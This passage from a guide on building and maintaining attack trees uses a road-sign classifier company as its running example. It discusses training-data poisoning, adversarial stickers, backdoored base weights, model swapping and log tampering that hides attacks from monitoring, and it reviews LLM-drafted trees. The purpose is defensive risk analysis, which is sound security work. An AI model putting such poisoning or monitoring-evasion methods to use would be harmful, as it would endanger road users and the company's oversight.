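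The road-sign tree gives a similar result. Adversarial examples need both (g), with probability 0.3, and (d), with probability 0.6. If sticker removal halves (d) to 0.3, the minimum of the two stays at 0.3, while their product falls from 0.18 to 0.09. An analyst who relied on the minimum would reject a defence that halves the attack's chance of success.

Taking the minimum does have advantages over multiplication. CVSS values aren't probabilities, so their product has no clear meaning. Splitting one step into two also can't lower the minimum, though it can lower the result of Yamaguchi and Aoki's formula. The minimum is a good way to find the hardest step on a path. To decide whether another defence on that path is worth adding, the analyst should estimate, even if only roughly, how many attackers each step would stop.

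## Checking a tree and keeping it up to date

Every method of choosing defences relies on the tree having the right branches. If an analyst joins two alternatives with AND, or leaves out an attack, the company may pay for a defence that attackers can easily avoid. Reviewers should therefore check the structure of the tree before its numbers, and at least one of them should be someone who didn't draw it.

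They can work through five steps:

1. At each AND or SAND node, ask whether the parent could succeed without each child in turn. At each OR node, ask whether each child is enough by itself.
2. For every leaf, write down the accounts, people, machines and keys that the attacker would need, and look for any that appear more than once.
3. Compare the leaves with a catalogue of known attacks.
4. Go through the system component by component and ask what an attacker could do to each.
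5. Give every leaf an owner and a test.

### Two faults in a small tree

Suppose an analyst at the road-sign company wants to know how an attacker could replace the model after the release test. The costs in this example are invented.

- Send the vehicles a swapped model that they accept (AND): 110
  - Log in to the update server: 20
  - Get the file signed: 40
  - Bribe a release engineer: 50

A reviewer checks an AND node with three children, a login, a signature and a bribe, by removing the children one at a time. Without the bribe, an attacker who has the login and the signature would still succeed. Without the login or the signature, the attacker could bribe an engineer who can both sign and publish files. The attack can succeed when any one child is missing, so the AND is wrong. The login and the signature belong together under an AND, with the bribe as an alternative to the pair.

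- Send the vehicles a swapped model that they accept (OR): 50
  - Use stolen access (AND): 60
    - Log in to the update server: 20
    - Get the file signed: 40
  - Bribe a release engineer: 50

This version passes the first step of the review because the attacker needs both a signed file and a way to send it. The vehicles would reject an unsigned file. The reviewer can find the remaining fault only by asking the release team what each leaf requires.

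| Leaf | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Log in to the update server | A release engineer's password |
| Get the file signed | Access to the signing service, which accepts the same password |
| Bribe a release engineer | A willing engineer |

One stolen password gives the attacker both the login and the signature, so stolen access costs 20 instead of 60, and the cost at the root falls from 50 to 20. A company that believed the second version would worry most about bribery, but it could do more by giving the signing service a separate login, which would bring the cost of stolen access back to 60.

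### Catalogues and checklists

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems. A reviewer can check whether the tree has a leaf that matches each technique. The first road-sign tree had no leaf for a compromised supplier. A reviewer who compared it with ATLAS's entry on the AI supply chain would have found that leaves (i) and (j), which cover tampering with the training program and supplying bad starting weights, were missing.

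An ATLAS technique with no matching leaf isn't always a gap in the tree. For example, ATLAS includes reconnaissance, such as reading a company's published research. An attacker on the road-sign classifier could skip this step, so it needs no leaf, although it might make a surrogate model cheaper to build. The comparison can also miss attacks, because a catalogue of attacks on AI is unlikely to include ones like leaf (r), covering stop signs with printed speed-limit signs.

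Before drawing their trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi used STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE-AI adapts it to the assets of a machine learning system, such as its training data and trained model. The reviewer considers each kind of threat to each component instead of starting from the attacker's goal. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components that a reviewer could start from, including data validation, labelling, the model repository and performance monitoring.

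| Component | Threat | What the answer adds to the road-sign tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures for the release test | Tampering: someone relabels them | Another way to achieve (f), passing the release test |
| Vehicles' logs | Tampering: someone alters the recorded outputs | A counter-attack on the defence at the root |
| Record of uploads | Repudiation: a contributor denies sending a picture | No new attack, but a slower clean-up |
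| On-board computer | Information disclosure: someone copies the weights | Nothing, because leaf (p) covers it |

The row on logs matters most because the company's strongest single defence was noticing the errors and ending them within a week. If attackers had a 50% chance of defeating that defence by altering the logs, the root probability would rise from 0.068 to 0.155.

Checking fifteen components against six kinds of threat produces 90 questions, and most of the answers are unrelated to stop signs. The reviewer should keep only the answers that reveal a route to the root or a way to weaken a defence.

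### An owner and a test for every leaf

A leaf's owner is a named person who would hear about a change that affects it. The owner can repeat the test, so the leaf's value doesn't depend on someone's memory of a meeting.

| Leaf | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Get write access to the training data | Head of data collection | Upload a marked picture from a new account and see whether it reaches the training set |
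| (b) Mislabelled images pass the checks and shift the decision | Head of labelling | Mix known false labels into the queue and count how many the labellers miss |
| (d) Put stickers on enough signs | Head of fleet operations | With the road authority's permission, put up harmless stickers and record how long they stay |
| (m) The swapped file passes the integrity checks | Release manager | Try to load an unsigned file and an outdated one onto a test vehicle |

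A test can change a value considerably. If the labellers turn out to miss 30 in 100 false labels instead of 10, an attacker can get 4,000 past them with 67 accounts instead of 200. (The labelling test covers just half of leaf (b), because it doesn't measure what the accepted pictures do to the model.)

Language models can write some of the tests. *STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns an existing attack tree for a vehicle into test scripts. A language model extracts the threats from the tree, and the system looks up relevant documents on automotive security. The model then writes the scripts, and the system uses a further prompt to judge them and sends weak ones back for revision.

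Khule and colleagues scored the scripts from 0 to 10 on how well they matched the tree, whether they would run and how complete they were. GPT-4.1 wrote 9 tests without STAF and 60 with it, of which 22 were unique, and its average score rose from 7.17 to 9.11. DeepSeek-V3's score for whether the scripts would run fell from 4.17 to zero, which made them unusable, but its average still rose from 5.11 to 5.50 because its other two scores increased. The evaluation covered only three scripts per version, so it is weak evidence that STAF helps, even with GPT-4.1. A system like this might help the road-sign company test its update process, but it wouldn't measure how often a printed sticker fools the classifier.

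### Attack graphs built from system configurations

A program can find attack routes through a company's computers that the people drawing the tree missed. MulVAL, an open-source tool, builds an attack graph from facts about the system and rules about attacks. Under one rule, for example, an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a program as a network service, the program has a flaw that a remote attacker can exploit, and the attacker can reach the service. This result can then satisfy a condition of another rule. The conditions of a rule form an AND, and different rules that lead to the same result form an OR.

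MulVAL's standard rules treat a training image like any other file. Bitton and colleagues added facts that record which data each model learns from and where both are stored, so MulVAL can derive how an attacker with write access to a file could gain control of a model's decisions.

At the road-sign company, such a graph might start with a known flaw in the labellers' web tool. An attacker uses the flaw to run code on the machine that hosts the tool, and that machine can write to the storage that holds the next model's training pictures. The hand-drawn tree has a leaf for breaking into the upload server but none for this route. Different teams may each know one of these facts, and the program combines them.

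MulVAL needs an accurate inventory of machines, software and network connections, and a rule for every attack technique. Bitton and colleagues say it requires "high maintenance", because someone has to add new flaws and techniques as they appear. A wrong rule also causes errors everywhere it applies, whereas a wrong AND in a hand-drawn tree affects one node.

Work by NIST supplies part of what these graphs need. Bitton and colleagues based their threat analysis on a NIST ontology for enterprise networks, which defines how assets, vulnerabilities, attackers and attacks relate to one another. The ontology helps an analyst notice gaps, such as an asset with no listed threat, but somebody still has to fill it in. MulVAL can also read software flaws from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. That database doesn't cover whether the company's own classifier is easy to fool, and network scanners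 can't detect an unguarded stop sign or an engineer in debt, so the hand-drawn tree is still the better place to record those risks.

Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts to compare the features that make attacks on machine learning severe. The experts agreed fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to get. Poisoning received a relatively low severity score, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to attackers needing write access to the training set. The road-sign company puts a copy of the model in every vehicle and accepts pictures from strangers, so neither judgement fits its case.

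### How well people read and draw trees

Some leaf owners will have no security training. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) tested 102 students at Leiden University, 53 in computer science and 49 mostly in law, governance or policy. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, then took an optional quiz on existing trees and drew three trees as homework.

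| Quiz topic | Limited technical background, correct | Computer science, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Root nodes | 91% | 89% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Defence nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference on leaf nodes was statistically significant. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough, and both groups found the trees useful. But the low scores on attack vectors suggest that managers may need an explanation along with the finished tree.

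Students did better at building trees. From a written description, 57 of 89 built a tree that matched the original on seven counts, such as the number of attack nodes and the number of ANDs. A tree could match on all seven and still differ from the original, for example by having the right number of ANDs in the wrong places. When students chose their own scenarios, a researcher rated 58 of 87 trees "largely correct" for completeness, but only 43 for having meaningful sub-goals.

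Schiele and Gadyatskaya found four recurring mistakes in students' trees. A few students mixed AND and OR under one parent, much like the first faulty tree above. Others attached several countermeasures to one node, gave a parent only one child, or gave a node two parents. The study's notation doesn't allow two parents, but many drawings of shared leaves need them, so a company should agree on its notation before a review.

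A tree's wording may matter more than its readers' background. An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found that computer scientists did better with fault trees, but some of the labels in that study were obscure, such as "sshd_bof(1,2)". Schiele and Gadyatskaya chose trees without such terms. Their participants were volunteers with better grades than the students who declined, so a typical group might do worse.

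Other studies found that people accept the method. Broccia and colleagues, in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), report that users understood the notation well enough and did better on practical tasks, such as extending an existing tree. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), Schiele and Gadyatskaya had 38 students with little technical background use attack-defence trees, attack graphs and CORAS, a notation with separate symbols for threats, vulnerabilities and assets. Acceptability did not differ significantly between the three. None of these studies shows that companies with a tree suffer fewer successful attacks.

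### Trees drafted by language models

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon Web Services that drafts attack trees from a program's source code. One language-model agent describes the application and another lists threats to it. Other agents then draw a tree for each threat and propose defences. A text-matching model links each step to an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Human experts can correct the results at three points.

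Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample cloud applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. For comparison, the same model produced the whole output in a single call. Three language-model raters scored the output, and a fourth agent could confirm or lower their scores. A score of 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good".

| Measure | ThreatForest | Single call |
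|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Links to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Proposed defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest's main advantage is that it lists more steps, but a longer list isn't necessarily more complete, because nobody knows how many real attacks either version missed. Leo and colleagues don't report what share of the trees human experts accepted, though they planned to have experts check the scores later. A rater from a different model family mostly agreed with the panel, but language models may still miss the same problems.

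ThreatForest also makes the mistake shown in the second faulty tree. It draws a separate tree for each threat, so a stolen account used in two threats appears twice. Its automatic checks cover only structure, such as whether every step has a valid parent, so they would pass a well-formed tree that uses AND incorrectly.

The program's probabilities deserve particular caution. It adjusts each step's estimated chance of success partly by how closely the step's wording resembles an ATT&CK entry, which is weak evidence of whether the step would work. The raters also judged 71% of the links between steps and ATT&CK entries indefensible.

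*SynAT* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drafts trees from questions and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model selects the relevant sentences, a second model extracts attack steps and their AND or OR relations, and fixed rules assemble the tree. The system scored 80.93% for steps and 87.81% for relations, where 100% means that it found every item and invented none.

Forum posts can contain early warnings of software flaws. Jiang and colleagues list five flaws that users had described before the official announcement, four of them more than 400 days before. But one of those posts was about a bug that occurred only with a certain compiler setting, and few readers would have recognised it as a security problem at the time.

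A drafted tree is most useful to the road-sign company as a list of suggestions. A system that reads source code could find a badly protected upload server, but it couldn't determine from the code who has a key to the workshop.

### What a finished tree can hide

Critics object that attack trees list only attacks that somebody already knows about. Attack graphs have the same limitation because their rules describe known techniques, and so do language models because they learn from what people have written. Schneier acknowledges the problem by including an "unknown attack" leaf, but this doesn't solve it. A better response is to include at least one defence that doesn't depend on which route the attacker takes, such as comparing the vehicles' logs with the map of stop signs.

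A tree can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Huawei's cloud company has a knowledge base of 241 attack trees, and Jiang and colleagues found that 77% of them had gone four years without an update. Some of those may still be correct, since an old attack can keep working for decades, but the collection lacked some well-known attacks. Although people can revise a tree whenever they like, Huawei's experience suggests that they won't unless revision is somebody's job.

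The most serious objection is that a tree looks more complete than it is. A diagram with 40 leaves and a probability at the root doesn't show how many attacks are missing. The company can roughly estimate that number by asking two people to list attacks independently. Suppose one lists 12, the other lists 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second person found a third of the first person's attacks, so their 10 may be about a third of all the attacks that exist. That suggests a total of 30, of which the two have found 18. If 8 attacks were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 15, of which they would have found 14.

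Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes the lists are independent and every attack is equally easy to find. Two people who have read the same papers will tend to miss the same attacks, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate. A language model's draft could serve as one of the lists if the analyst hasn't seen it and somebody first removes attacks that wouldn't work.

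### When to revise the tree

An annual review is easy to schedule, but the system can change between reviews, so the company should also reopen the tree after certain events.

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A new source of training pictures | (a), which may need another route, and (b) and (c), because the existing checks may not suit the source |
| A new base model | (j) and (k) for backdoors, and (g), because attackers may be able to download the same model |
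| A more frequent retraining schedule | (h), because poisoned pictures reach a model sooner |
| A change to the release process | (e), (f) and (m), including who can sign files |
| A published attack or attack tool | The cost and probability of the leaves it affects |
| An incident, or a test with an unexpected result | The leaf concerned and every attack that uses it |
| Expansion into another country | The root goal, because the signs and the map will differ |

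The leaf owners should report these events, since a security analyst may not hear that the data team has signed with a new supplier. Most events require only a new value or one extra leaf.

Suppose somebody publishes a tool that makes sticker patterns for road signs. The analyst tests it on the classifier, then lowers the cost of (g) from 6 to 2 and raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.5. In the seven-leaf tree, the cheapest attack now costs 10 instead of 14, and the probability that at least one attack works rises from 0.242 to 0.348. Sticker removal would reduce that probability to 0.136 and is still the best of the three preventive defences, so the company has a stronger reason to pay for it.
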